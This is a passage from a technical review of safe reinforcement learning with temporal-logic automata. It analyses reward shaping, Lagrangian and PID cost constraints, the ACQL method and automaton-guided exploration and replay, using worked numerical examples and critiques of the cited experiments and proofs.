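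Many algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly, which can cause another mismatch. If a program keeps the old potential for the state a step leaves but uses the new potential for the state it enters, the terms no longer cancel. Bahrpeyma notes that recomputing both with the current potential is sound at any given moment, because this is ordinary shaping with that potential. But each time the potential changes, so do the values the network has to learn, and the theorem does not cover how this affects training.

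### An unsafe optimum stays unsafe

A potential can also come from the distance to violation. For the hot-zone rule, let h0, h1, h2 and h3 have potentials 3, 2, 1 and 0, and let the episode end at h3. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the added rewards are:

| Step | Added reward |
|---|---|
| stay in h0 | −0.3 |
| h0 to h1 | −1.2 |
| h1 to h2 | −1.1 |
| h2 to h3 (violation) | −1.0 |
| h2 back to h0 | 1.7 |

The robot receives a larger deduction as soon as it enters the heat, two steps before it can break the rule. But the shaping adds no net penalty for breaking the rule, because a robot that walks straight into a violation receives $-1.2 - 0.99 - 0.81 = -3.0$, the same total as a robot that stays cool forever ($-0.3/0.1 = -3.0$).

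Shaping does not change which policy is optimal for the designer's objective. If that policy breaks the rule in 5% of runs, shaping does not lower that rate. To change it, the designer has to raise the penalty, constrain the violations separately or block them.

The theorem also guarantees nothing about behaviour during learning. Early deductions can steer the robot away from the heat before its first violation, which a penalty applied only at h3 cannot do. But the robot still takes random actions to explore, and the theorem does not limit how many violations these cause.

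### Replacing the reward

Bahrpeyma's review separates methods that add a term to the task reward from methods that replace it. The theorems above apply directly only to added terms. Among these, the review distinguishes terms computed by a fixed rule from terms whose rule changes during training. A potential on automaton states is a fixed rule because the number assigned to each state stays the same, even though the potential's value changes as the automaton moves between states. The automated shaping in *Reward Machines*, which takes its potentials from value iteration on the automaton, uses a fixed rule of this kind.

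Kwon and colleagues replace the reward with one based on the distance to acceptance. Their "progression reward" equals the decrease in that distance. Their "hybrid reward" multiplies this decrease by $1-\eta$ and subtracts $\eta$ times the current distance on each step where the automaton state stays the same.

Neither version guarantees that the best policy finishes the task. In the flag example, the robot has 25 steps to collect both the orange and blue flags. The table gives the returns of three routes with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The last two columns show an adaptive version of each reward after one update.

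| Route | Progression | Hybrid | Adaptive progression | Adaptive hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue flag after 10 steps, then time runs out | 0.39 | −1.15 | 0.39 | −0.52 |
| orange flag after 16 steps, blue after 20 | 0.34 | −1.33 | 13.85 | 12.97 |
| yellow flag after 5 steps (failure) | 0 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.35 |

The progression reward favours the nearby blue flag because a decrease in distance brings less reward the later it comes. The hybrid reward favours failing by touching the yellow flag, because each step before the first flag carries a penalty of 0.2 and touching the yellow flag ends the episode. The step onto the yellow flag carries no penalty, because the method counts negative progress as zero.

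The adaptive version checks the success rate after every $N$ episodes. If the rate is below a threshold, the program finds the stage that the current policy reaches and adds a constant $\theta$ to the distance of every state at least that far from success. Suppose the policy collects only the blue flag and $\theta = 100$. The states with one flag go from distance 1 to 101, the initial state goes from 2 to 102, and success stays at 0. Collecting the second flag now gives a reward of 101, so the route that completes the task has by far the highest return. The hybrid version also divides $\eta$ by $\theta$ to keep the penalties from growing with the distances.

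Potential-based shaping does not need this repair. If completing the task earns a reward of 1 and the potential is 0 whenever an episode ends, including at the time limit, shaping adds the same total of 2 to all three routes. Only the completing route earns the task reward, so it ranks first.

Replacing the reward makes more sense when the task is impossible. If the robot can't reach the orange flag, no route earns the task reward, and potential-based shaping adds the same amount to every route. Collecting the blue flag is then no better than touching the yellow one. The progression reward gives partial credit for collecting the blue flag, which is what Kwon and colleagues want.

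The paper's example shows that the hybrid version can still train the agent to behave unsafely until a later update corrects the reward. If the orange flag is out of reach, only the first and last rows of the table remain. After one update, touching the yellow flag, the one thing the task forbids, still returns more than collecting the blue one (−0.35 against −0.52). An agent that learns this policy triggers another update, which raises the reward for the first flag to about 101 and makes collecting the blue flag return more.

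Kwon and colleagues prove that, after finitely many updates with a large enough $\theta$, some optimal policy makes the best possible progress. The proof requires $\theta$ to exceed $\sigma/(p\gamma^{H-1})$, where $\sigma$ is the gap in return that the update has to close, $p$ is the probability of the run that makes the progress, and $H$ is the length of an episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $H = 25$ and $p = 0.01$, $\theta$ must be more than 1,250 times the gap. The theorem also defines a policy's progress as the best stage it can reach, however unlikely, so a policy that finishes the task once in a thousand runs counts as fully successful.

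### Evidence for adaptive rewards

The experiments used four simulated tasks: fetching coffee and mail in an office, driving a taxi, touching coloured balls in a set order, and making a cheetah-like robot run. Each task had an ordinary version, a version with noisy controls, and a version that was impossible to complete, for example because the office was blocked or balls were missing. Kwon and colleagues ran every method ten times. The baselines were three learning algorithms for reward machines, all with automated potential-based shaping.

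The learning curves show that the adaptive rewards generally led to higher success rates and earlier convergence. The largest gains came in the impossible tasks, where the baselines learned little. These gains partly reflect a difference in objectives. The tests gave one point for each subgoal, and the adaptive rewards also gave credit for subgoals, while the baselines were rewarded only for completing the task.

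In a separate experiment on the ordinary versions of the office and taxi tasks, the baselines performed worse when they also received a reward of 1 for each intermediate step. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the shaping may have contributed, since it can give a positive reward for entering a failure state. This happens when unfinished states have negative potentials and both endings have a potential of 0. The experiment did not include the impossible tasks, so it does not show how rewards for partial progress would affect the baselines there.

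The adaptive method had no advantage in two of the tasks. In the noisy office, two of the three baselines did better, possibly because the adaptive agent settled on a nearby coffee machine that made the rest of its route longer. With the running robot, a reward of 1 for any decrease in distance did about as well as the adaptive method. That task consists of five equally spaced targets in a line, so counting the remaining targets already measures the distance correctly.

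### Tasks that never end

For a robot that patrols a building indefinitely, a designer may care about the average reward per step rather than discounted reward. The shaping term then has no discount factor, and the added rewards over $T$ steps sum to $\Phi(q_T) - \Phi(q_0)$. If the potential is bounded, this sum divided by $T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows, so shaping leaves every policy's average reward unchanged.

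Keeping a discount factor in the shaping term would break this. Over a long run, the average added reward would be $-(1-\gamma)$ times the average potential. Suppose the patrolling robot has potential 0 at its charger and −1 elsewhere. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot would receive an added reward of 0.1 for every step it stayed away from the charger, so a potential meant to attract it to the charger would reward it for staying away.

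Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues developed shaping for this setting in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2021). As Kwon and colleagues describe it, a designer writes domain knowledge as a temporal-logic formula, and the method turns the formula into an additional reward. Kwon and colleagues did not compare this method directly with their own, because its formula gives advice about how to do the task, while theirs defines the task.

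### Distance to violation against return distance

An ablation by Goodall and Belardinelli compares the two kinds of distance on a safety automaton. The agent moved on a 15 × 15 grid where it slipped 10% of the time, and earned a reward of 1 for each coloured goal it reached. The rule required an agent that entered a certain kind of cell to stay there for one more step. Goodall and Belardinelli added the shaping term to a cost, which the agent tries to minimize, so a high potential marks a bad state.

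One potential came from value iteration on the automaton and was higher for states closer to a violation. The other was the return distance, which they adapted from cycle experience replay. They tried both with two learners. RECREG-ModelFree, the version of their method that learns without a model of the environment, uses the cost to train a backup policy solely for safety. QL-λ is Q-learning with a fixed multiple of the cost subtracted from the reward.

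| Learner | Potential from closeness to violation | Potential from return distance |
|---|---|---|
| RECREG-ModelFree | slightly less stable, suboptimal result | more stable, optimal result |
| QL-λ | collapsed to a safe policy with no reward | better safety and better task performance |

Goodall and Belardinelli report these outcomes in learning curves and descriptions, without a table of final values. They attribute the collapse of QL-λ to its sensitivity to small changes in the cost, which can upset the balance between safety and reward. But if the conditions of the shaping theorem hold, a potential cannot change which policy best balances the two. The collapse must therefore come from the learning process or from a broken condition.

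It is unclear which automaton the ablation used. The automaton for this rule has 22 states in the description of the ablation but 4 in the description of the environment, which assigns the 22 states to the rule with a ten-step deadline. With 22 states, the product would be 5.5 times as large as with 4. The printed formula, $(\neg B \wedge \bigcirc B) \to \bigcirc B$, does not help identify the automaton because it is true of every trace.

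If the automaton has four states, the two potentials give similar advice:

| State | Distance to violation | Return distance |
|---|---|---|
| outside the cell (initial) | 2 | 0 |
| just entered | 1 | 2 |
| stayed for the extra step | 3 | 1 |
| violated | 0 | infinite |

Among the three states without a violation, both measures rank "just entered" as the worst and count staying as progress. They differ only in which of the other two states they rank best. This makes it less likely that the difference in results comes from the kind of distance alone.

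The potentials also differ in scale. Value iteration with a discount factor of 0.9 and a value of 1 for causing a violation gives the three states the values 0.9, 1 and 0.81. These differ by at most 0.19, while the states' return distances differ by up to 2. QL-λ multiplied the cost by 10 in this environment, so the return distance changed the reward by up to about 20, while reaching a goal gave a reward of 1.

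Goodall and Belardinelli define the return distance of a violated state as infinite, as in the last row. A learner on a slippery grid cannot use an infinite value, and their definition gives no finite substitute. If the code used a large number and ended the episode at a violation, it added a penalty to the objective, which could explain the better safety. If it used 0, a violation would have cancelled the penalty for having entered the cell.

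RECREG's backup policy counts costs without discounting until a violation occurs, so that late violations count as much as early ones. But the printed shaping term contains the ordinary discount factor $\gamma$. If the code combined the two as printed, successive shaping terms would not cancel, and each step in a state with potential $v$ would lower the total cost by $(1-\gamma)v$. With the potential based on closeness to violation, the agent would gain by staying in more dangerous states.

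The ablation shows that the choice of potential can make a large difference in practice. But it covers one rule on one grid, and the two potentials differ in target, in scale and possibly in how they treat violations. A fairer test would give both potentials the same range and set both to 0 wherever an episode ends.

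## Keeping safety as a separate constraint

Potential-based shaping leaves the designer's objective unchanged, so a reward that favours an unsafe policy keeps favouring it. Suppose the delivery robot can choose between two routes:

| Route | Average task return | Chance of breaking the hot-zone rule |
|---|---|---|
| fast, through the heat | 0.9 | 20% |
| slow, around the heat | 0.6 | 0% |

With a penalty of 2 for a violation, the fast route is worth $0.9 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.5$, so the robot takes the slow one. If the designer later doubles the reward for deliveries, the fast route is worth $1.8 - 0.4 = 1.4$ and the slow one 1.2. The robot then takes the fast route and breaks the rule in one run out of five, although the penalty has not changed.

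Experiments by Quint and colleagues show how hard it is to predict a penalty's effects and so choose the right one. In Atari games, they tried fixed penalties of up to 0.01 per violation. For the rule against repeating a direction four times, a penalty of 0.001 gave the fewest violations in Breakout, while 0.01 did in Seaquest. For a simulated running robot that had to avoid jerking its joints back and forth, raising the penalty from zero first increased the reward from about 1,459 to 2,524, then reduced it to 639. Violations per episode fell from about 81 to 17 over the same range.

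With a constraint, the best policy no longer depends on the scale of the reward. If the designer limits violations to 5%, the best policy takes the fast route in a quarter of the runs, even if the delivery reward doubles.

### Turning automaton states into costs

Quint and colleagues assign a cost to each automaton state. Their labelling function can also take the agent's action as input, so a rule can forbid patterns of movement such as left, right, left, right.

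The designer still has to decide when to charge the cost. Suppose a run lasts from step 0 to step 99, and the robot completes three hot steps in a row at step 20 and again at step 60. Without discounting, three reasonable choices give very different totals:

| Cost of 1 for | Total for this run | What a limit on the average restricts |
|---|---|---|
| entering h3 for the first time | 1 | the probability of a violation |
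| every step spent in h3 | 80 | the time that remains after the first violation |
| every violation, with a reset to h0 after each | 2 | the number of violations |

Charging for every step in h3 makes an early violation far more expensive than a late one, which is rarely what the rule intends.

In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) give each rule a weight, which is added to the cost when the automaton detects a violation. If a rule requires the agent to reach a goal, the cost stays high until the agent gets there. The total therefore combines delays with violations, so a slow but safe agent can have the same cost as a fast, unsafe one. Unless each rule has its own limit, an agent that never breaks one rule can also reach the shared limit by repeatedly breaking another.

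### A price that adjusts during training

Most methods for constrained problems use a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which combines the return and the excess cost into

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

The policy tries to make this quantity large. After each round of training, the program compares the measured cost $\hat J_c$ with the limit $d$ and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha(\hat J_c - d)\big),$$

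where $\alpha$ is the step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as a learned price of violating the constraint. The agent still maximizes reward minus a penalty, but the program raises the penalty while violations exceed the limit and lowers it when they fall below.

Many implementations combine the multiplier with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that improves a neural policy in small steps. PPO estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average choice in the same state. The constrained version estimates one advantage for reward and one for cost, then subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage.

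The two-route example shows that the update adapts to the scale of the rewards but allows violations while it does so. The routes are equally good when $0.9 - 0.2\lambda = 0.6$, so at $\lambda = 1.5$. Doubling the rewards raises this value to 3, and the update finds either value without manual tuning. But suppose the multiplier starts at 0, with $\alpha = 1$ and a limit of 0.05. While the robot takes the fast route, each update adds $0.20 - 0.05 = 0.15$, so the multiplier takes ten rounds to reach 1.5, and the robot breaks the rule in 20% of runs during those rounds.

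After that, the multiplier moves back and forth around 1.5. Each round on the fast route raises it by 0.15 and each round on the slow route lowers it by 0.05, so the robot spends one round in four on the fast route. The violation rate averages 5% over training, but no individual policy has that rate. If training stops while the robot is using the fast route, the final policy violates the rule four times as often as the limit allows. A neural policy changes more gradually and can settle on a mixture of the routes, but the update doesn't guarantee that it will.

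### Oscillation and overshoot

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace this behaviour to the form of the update. It adds up past errors, which engineers call integral control, and such a controller tends to react late and then go too far. They add a term for the current error and a term for its rate of change. With $\delta = \hat J_c - d$, the multiplier becomes

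$$\lambda = K_P\,\delta + K_I \sum \delta + K_D\,\Delta\delta,$$

where $\Delta\delta$ is the change in $\delta$ since the last update and negative results count as zero. The first term responds to a violation at once, and the last responds when violations start to rise. Stooke and colleagues report better results and less sensitivity to settings in Safety Gym.

The designer must now choose three gains instead of one step size. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark and software library, a large $K_P$ makes the multiplier oscillate, while a small one makes it slow. A large $K_D$ makes it react to noise. A low starting value for the multiplier also delays the agent's search for safe policies.

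A strict limit can also keep the Lagrange multiplier high long after the robot stops breaking the rule. Suppose an untrained robot breaks the rule in 90% of runs and the limit is 5%. Each update adds 0.85 to the sum of errors, which reaches 17 after 20 updates. Once the robot stops breaking the rule, each update subtracts only 0.05. With $K_I = 1$, the multiplier takes about 310 updates to fall to 1.5, and the robot avoids the heat entirely until then. With a limit of 0, the sum can never fall, because the measured violation rate cannot be negative.

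*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the sum of the errors with a running average. This keeps the penalty weight from building up, but the weight also fades once the policy meets the limit. To hold the weight at 1.5, the error has to stay above zero. If $K_P$ and $K_I$ add up to 100, the error must stay at 0.015, which means a violation rate of 6.5% instead of 5%.

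### What an average can hide

Even a perfectly tuned multiplier controls only the average cost. Quint and colleagues used a limit of 25 per episode in Safety Gym. A policy meets that limit exactly if it has 250 violations in one episode out of ten and none in the others.

The theory behind these methods gives little more assurance. Zhang and colleagues prove that the policy and multiplier in their method, PPO-LTL, come close on average to a stationary point, where small changes bring no improvement. But their bound for the constraint contains a term on the order of the largest possible gap between cost and limit. No policy can exceed that gap, so the bound does not show that the agent comes close to meeting the limit.

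Zhang and colleagues report fewer violations than competing methods across two environments. Their results in ZonesEnv, where a robot moves among coloured zones, do not support this claim well. Plain PPO, without any constraint, had the lowest rate of hitting walls:

| Method | Reward | Wall-hit rate | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 17.95 | 3.7% | none |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.23 | 6.0% | 0.00 |
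| PPO-LTL, version A | 17.86 | 4.3% | 0.0048 |
| PPO-LTL, version B | 18.61 | 4.7% | 0.0018 |

The experiment used three random seeds, and the rates varied by 2 to 3.5 percentage points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. The wall-hit rate is also a poor measure of the method because the costs came from temporal-logic rule violations, which the table does not report. PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier was zero at the end of training, so the constraint had no influence on the policy at that point.

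### Giving the network the automaton state

Quint and colleagues were early to state the full approach, which is to write the constraint as an automaton, derive the cost from it and give the policy the automaton's state as input. Without that state, the policy lacks the memory it needs, however high the multiplier on the cost.

Quint and colleagues shorten the one-hot vector before it enters the network. A layer trained together with the policy turns $|Q|$ automaton states into $\lfloor \log_2 |Q| \rfloor$ numbers, so the four states of the hot-zone automaton become two numbers. They found that the agent with this input generally performed worse than the agent without it at the very start of training, while the encoding was still changing, but soon overtook it.

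They compared the two versions of PPO-Lagrangian on twelve Safety Gym tasks, measuring return and cost relative to unconstrained PPO. The version with the automaton state strictly dominated the other in 6 of the 12 tasks, meaning it was at least as good on both return and cost and better on at least one.

The count depends on which cost one uses. The figure of 6 matches the cost accumulated over all of training, which the automaton state reduced in 11 tasks. With violations in the last 25 episodes instead, the number of dominated tasks drops to 4. A few of the tasks explain the difference:

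| Task | Return, with state / without | Training cost, with / without | Final violations, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Push2 | 0.256 / 0.025 | 0.124 / 0.202 | 0.086 / 0.115 |
| Point-Goal2 | 0.195 / 0.021 | 0.078 / 0.155 | 0.083 / 0.062 |
| Car-Button2 | 0.031 / 0.009 | 0.076 / 0.078 | 0.147 / 0.009 |

The result for Car-Push2 is a clear improvement, with ten times the return and fewer violations. In Car-Button2, both agents earned almost nothing, and the agent with the automaton state had about 16 times as many violations at the end. This counts as a win for that agent only because its training cost was 0.002 lower. The table gives no spread between runs, so readers cannot tell whether such a small difference is real.

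In the Atari experiments, agents with the automaton state and a penalty broke the rules much less than unconstrained agents. In Breakout, violations of the repeated-direction rule fell from 13.59 to 0.45 per 100 steps, while the average score rose from 272 to 297. In Seaquest, they fell from 9.74 to 2.71, and the score dropped from 2,250 to 1,859. But the unconstrained agents had neither the penalty nor the automaton state, so the comparison does not show how much the state contributed. Quint and colleagues also picked the settings with the fewest violations for each game and rule, so the results are better than a designer could expect from a single choice of settings.

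### A cost that rises before the violation

A cost that appears only at the violation teaches the agent little about the steps leading up to it. If the penalty is large, an agent may respond to its first violations by avoiding a whole region, which slows exploration. Quint and colleagues therefore add a shaping term:

$$c'(q_{t-1}, q_t) = c(q_t) + \beta\big(\gamma\,\Phi(q_t) - \Phi(q_{t-1})\big).$$

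The factor $\beta$ sets the size of the added cost. The potential comes from the expected time to violation:

$$\Phi(q) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{\mathbb{E}_\pi[t_v(q)]\,/\,t_{\text{base}}},$$

where $t_v(q)$ is the number of steps from a visit to $q$ until the next violation under the current policy. With a baseline $t_{\text{base}}$ of 100 steps, the values are:

| Expected time to violation | Potential |
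|---|---|
| 200 steps | 0.25 |
| 100 steps | 0.50 |
| 25 steps | 0.84 |

With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, moving from the 100-step state to the 25-step state adds $0.99 \times 0.84 - 0.50 \approx 0.33$ to the cost, and moving back subtracts about 0.35. This form of shaping is meant to keep the optimal policies the same.

This distance to violation depends on the environment and the agent's behaviour, unlike the hop count. A motor one automaton step from violation gets a low potential if the agent always cools it in time. Quint and colleagues estimate the expected times from past runs and update them only between episodes, so the potential stays fixed within each episode. They set the baseline to the episode length divided by the violation limit. For 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, the baseline is 40 steps, which is the average spacing between violations if the agent reaches the limit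 exactly.

The potential still depends only on the automaton state, so it averages over the agent's possible locations. The expected time can also be misleading. Suppose half of all visits to h2 lead to a violation on the next step and the other half are never followed by one. The expected time is then infinite and the potential is 0, as if h2 were perfectly safe. Finite episodes prevent infinite estimates, but the estimate then depends on how the program counts runs without a violation.

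In Safety Gym, the dense cost improved return for a given level of cost only when the penalty was small. Agents with small penalties earned high returns but broke the rule often, so the dense cost helped least when the designer wanted few violations. One likely explanation is that larger penalties make violations rare, which lengthens the expected times and pushes every potential towards zero. At an expected time of 800 steps, the potential in the table above would be about 0.004.

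### Constraining the worst moment

ACQL, the method by Manganaris and colleagues that derives a safety condition from each automaton state, replaces the summed cost with the lowest safety value along a run. The safety value $c_t$ is the robustness of the current condition, and the constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\min_{t} c_t\Big] > \mathcal{L},$$

with the safety limit $\mathcal{L}$ set to 0.

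Manganaris and colleagues argue that the minimum is easier to learn than a sum. Predicting a total cost requires an accurate estimate of how many violations will occur over a long future. The agent only needs to know whether any will occur, which the sign of the minimum shows. A limit of 0 also works whatever the size of the costs, so there is no budget to tune.

ACQL trains a network $Q^c(s,a)$ to predict the minimum after taking action $a$. Its target at each step is

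$$y_t = \gamma_c \min\big\{c_t,\ Q^c(s_{t+1}, \pi(s_{t+1}))\big\} + (1-\gamma_c)\,c_t.$$

The safety discount factor $\gamma_c$ sets how much the future counts. Suppose the current value is 0.5 and the network predicts −0.4 for the next state. The action looks safe with $\gamma_c = 0.5$, which gives a target of 0.05, but unsafe with $\gamma_c = 0.98$, which gives a target of about −0.38.

A second network, $Q^r$, predicts the task reward. Among the actions with $Q^c$ above 0, the agent takes the one with the highest $Q^r$:

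| Action | $Q^r$ | $Q^c$ | |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight on | 0.8 | −0.3 | rejected |
| left | 0.6 | 0.2 | chosen |
| right | 0.4 | 0.5 | allowed |

The agent would make this choice however large the reward for going straight. If every action has a negative safety value, the agent takes the one whose value is highest. The rule requires the program to compare all actions, so the experiments used small sets of movements, such as the four compass directions.

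ACQL's networks receive the current subgoals as input instead of the full automaton state, and the current safety condition selects one of several output layers. This saves capacity when many automaton states share a safety condition, but it can remove the count that some rules depend on. If a rule bans four hot steps in a row, the states after one and two hot steps have the same safety condition and the same subgoal. The networks cannot distinguish these states when the robot is in the same cell, even though the robot has one fewer step to get out after two hot steps than after one.

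### What the convergence proof requires

Manganaris and colleagues state that ACQL converges to the optimal policy, which never breaks the rule if that is possible. In their proof, three quantities change at different speeds. The safety values change fastest, so they track the current policy. The reward values change more slowly, and $\gamma_c$ rises towards 1 more slowly still. Step sizes of $n^{-0.6}$, $n^{-0.8}$ and $n^{-1}$ after $n$ updates, in that order, would satisfy the proof's conditions.

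The proof also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and that every state has an action with a safety value above the limit. The experiments do not satisfy these assumptions. They used neural networks on continuous states and capped $\gamma_c$ at 0.98, and the paper lists a single constant learning rate.

The cap limits how far ahead the network can detect danger. Suppose the safety value is 0.5 at every step until an unavoidable violation $k$ steps ahead, where the value is −0.5. Repeating the update gives $Q^c = 0.5 - \gamma_c^k$. With $\gamma_c = 0.98$, this is negative only for $k$ up to 34. The network would therefore rate an action as safe even if it made a violation unavoidable 50 steps later.

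The proof has gaps even when its assumptions hold. The printed update for $\gamma_c$ converges to 1/2 instead of 1. This is apparently a slip, because the next part of the proof uses the correct equation. A harder problem is that the policy switches abruptly when the values of two actions cross. The theorem on different speeds requires the safety values to change smoothly as the reward values change, and the paper does not show that they do.

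Randomness causes the most serious problem. According to the proof, the update computes the expected minimum, but averaging and taking a minimum do not commute. Suppose the safety value is 0.2 now and 1 at the next step, and a coin flip then decides whether it stays at 1 or drops to −0.4. The minimum over the run is 0.2 or −0.4, which average −0.1, so the constraint fails. With $\gamma_c = 1$, the update first averages 1 and −0.4 to get 0.3, then takes the smaller of 0.2 and 0.3, which is 0.2. The agent therefore accepts an action that leads to a violation half the time.

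Even with a corrected update, the constraint would not guarantee that every run follows the rule, because it applies to an average over runs. A policy with a minimum of 0.5 in 90% of runs and −0.5 in the rest has an expected minimum of 0.4, so it satisfies the constraint but breaks the rule in 10% of runs. Both problems disappear in a deterministic environment, because each action has only one outcome.

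### Results on simulated robots

Manganaris and colleagues tested ACQL on five tasks each for a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot called Ant. The forbidden regions were defined only in the task formula, with no physical obstacles. For every combination, they trained agents with five random seeds for 5 million steps and tested each in 16 episodes of 1,000 steps. Ant's actions were four walking skills that another algorithm had already learned in 50 million steps of training.

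The baselines were the Logical Options Framework, which trains a separate policy for each subgoal, and a reward-machine method with automated shaping. The options method subtracts 1,000 for each unsafe step, and the reward-machine method ends the episode at a violation. Averaged over the three robots, the success rates were:

| Task | ACQL | Logical options | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| two goals in order | 94% | 96% | 0.4% |
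| two goals in any order | 97% | 90% | 21% |
| one goal, avoid a region | 93% | 8% | 3% |
| avoid a region until the first goal, then reach a second | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| visit two goals repeatedly, avoid a region | 74% | 0% | 0% |

For the repeating task, success meant at least one full loop without a violation.

Training was sometimes unreliable, which is not visible in the averages. On the task where the region is forbidden only until the first goal is reached, the point mass succeeded 60% of the time, with a standard deviation of 54.8 points. With five seeds, this is possible only if three agents always succeeded and two always failed. Manganaris and colleagues describe the agents as "consistently safe", which is too strong for this result.

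They also trained a policy for a six-joint robot arm, which had to reach three points inside a storage cabinet without touching the wall or the table. It succeeded in all 16 simulated test runs. The same policy then worked on a real arm, in a cabinet whose geometry matched the simulation exactly. The paper doesn't report the number of real trials or their success rate, so this demonstration doesn't measure how safe the policy is on the real arm.

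### What the ablations and baselines can show

Two ablations tested parts of ACQL. Removing hindsight relabelling, a replay technique that lets the agent learn from goals it reached by accident, reduced success from 91.5% to 12.9%. Replacing the minimum with a summed cost reduced success on the safety tasks from 75.4% to 4.6%. Both comparisons left out the repeating task. The 75.4% does not match the main results, where the same safety tasks average 87.5%, but the drop is large with either figure.

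ACQL gives the agent a graded signal that falls as it approaches a forbidden region. The ablation that replaced the minimum with a sum also removed this signal, because it assigned a cost only after a violation. Manganaris and colleagues tried cost limits of 0, 10, 40 and 60 and kept the best. If an unsafe step costs 1, a limit of 10 permits several violations, while a limit of 0 makes the agent reject a safe action whenever the network slightly overestimates its cost. A limit of 0.5 might have done better. The ablated agent also applied the limit directly when choosing actions, without a Lagrange multiplier, so the result does not show that ACQL beats the usual Lagrangian methods.

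The choice of baselines leaves the same question open. A Lagrangian learner on the product MDP would have been a natural baseline. Manganaris and colleagues excluded standard safe-learning algorithms because these need substantial changes to handle temporal-logic tasks, but Quint and colleagues had already combined PPO-Lagrangian with an automaton state, and two of the three safety tasks have a forbidden region that never changes.

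Neither baseline used hindsight relabelling, and ACQL itself rarely succeeded without it. The reward-machine method failed at most tasks that had no safety rule, so its failures at tasks with one are weak evidence about how it handles safety. The comparison with logical options is more informative because that method reached goals about as well as ACQL. It had 5 million training steps for each subgoal but almost always failed when there was a region to avoid, so its large fixed penalty did not work in these tasks.

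ACQL's promise of safety applies only after training has converged. At the start, the safety network has not yet learned which actions are dangerous. Throughout training, the agent also takes a random action 10% of the time without checking that action's safety value, or about 100 unchecked actions in an episode of 1,000 steps. Manganaris and colleagues plot reward and success during training but do not report how many safety violations occurred. The robot arm's violations during training all took place in simulation.

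## Using progress to direct exploration and replay

With random exploration, as in ACQL, a robot has to reach the shelf and then the desk by chance before it receives its first reward. The automaton can shorten this search without changing what the robot is rewarded for. It can guide the robot's exploratory actions or supply extra training examples from steps the robot has already taken.

### Steering exploratory actions

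Wang, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Mission-driven Exploration for Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Task Specifications*, start from a deep Q-network (DQN), a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the Q-values. A DQN usually explores by taking a random action with probability $\epsilon$. Wang and colleagues split the exploratory share in two, so that $\epsilon = \delta_b + \delta_e$:

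$$a = \begin{cases} \arg\max_{a'} Q(s,q,a') & \text{with probability } 1-\epsilon \\ a_b & \text{with probability } \delta_b \\ \text{a random action} & \text{with probability } \delta_e. \end{cases}$$

The program finds the biased action $a_b$ as follows:

1. It deletes automaton transitions that would require the robot to be in two places at once.
2. It computes each automaton state's distance to acceptance as a hop count.
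3. It picks at random a next automaton state whose hop count is one lower than the current one.
4. It picks at random a location whose label triggers that transition.
5. A second network $g$ proposes an action that leads towards this location.

For the delivery robot in t0, the next state is t1 and the location is the shelf. The first step stops the program from looking for a cell that is both the shelf and the desk.

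The program trains $g$ before reinforcement learning begins. It divides each training map into 144 cells and simulates each of the robot's 23 actions 20 times from many starting points. It discards actions whose chance of avoiding forbidden cells is more than 0.1 below that of the safest action. It then picks the remaining action that leaves the shortest average route to the target, and trains $g$ to imitate these choices. The input to $g$ includes the distances to the two nearest obstacles, which helps it work on new maps.

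In the experiments, $\delta_b$ and $\delta_e$ both start at 0.5, so at first every action is exploratory and half are biased. Both then decline, and $\delta_b$ drops to zero after 200,000 episodes.

### Results at equal training time

Wang and colleagues report success rates after equal training time and do not give a speed-up factor. A simulated wheeled robot started from 120 random positions and had 500 steps to reach accepting states at least twice without a violation. The baselines were an ordinary DQN, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC). They were given extra training time to match the time the new method spent training $g$.

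| Task | Obstacles | Hours | New method, training maps / new maps | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three regions in any order | 3–5 | 6.5 | behind SAC, ahead of DQN and PPO | SAC |
| three regions in any order | 10–12 | 13.3 | 72.5% / 63% | about 0% |
| four regions, one only after another | 3–5 | 42.5 | 70.8% / 62.5% | 22.5% (DQN) |
| two regions in order, two others repeatedly | 3–5 | 36.5 | 88.3% / 42.5% | 0% |

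The method did no better than SAC on the easiest task but much better on the others. The hop count may explain only part of this advantage, because the network $g$ also learned from maps of the forbidden cells and from a simulator. The printed procedure runs up to $144 \times 23 \times 20 = 66{,}240$ simulated steps for each starting point. The baselines got extra training time but none of this information. The paper does not test a version that uses the same $g$ but visits regions at random, so it is unclear how much the automaton contributes.

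### Replaying a step from every automaton state

Counterfactual replay needs neither a map nor a simulator. *Reward Machines* calls it counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After each step from $s$ to $s'$, the program goes through every automaton state $\bar q$ and works out what would have happened to the automaton if it had been in $\bar q$. It then stores the example

$$\big((s,\bar q),\ a,\ \bar r,\ (s',\ \delta(\bar q, L(s')))\big),$$

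where $\bar r$ is the reward for that transition.

Suppose the robot crosses the desk's cell on its way to the shelf, and later waits in the hot cell $c$ for a second step. The two steps produce these examples, with the task and heat automata treated separately:

| Step | Automaton state | Next state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| onto the desk | t0 (real) | t0 | no reward |
| onto the desk | t1 | t2 | reward for delivery |
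| wait in $c$ | h0 | h1 | no cost |
| wait in $c$ | h1 (real) | h2 | no cost |
| wait in $c$ | h2 | h3 | cost of a violation |

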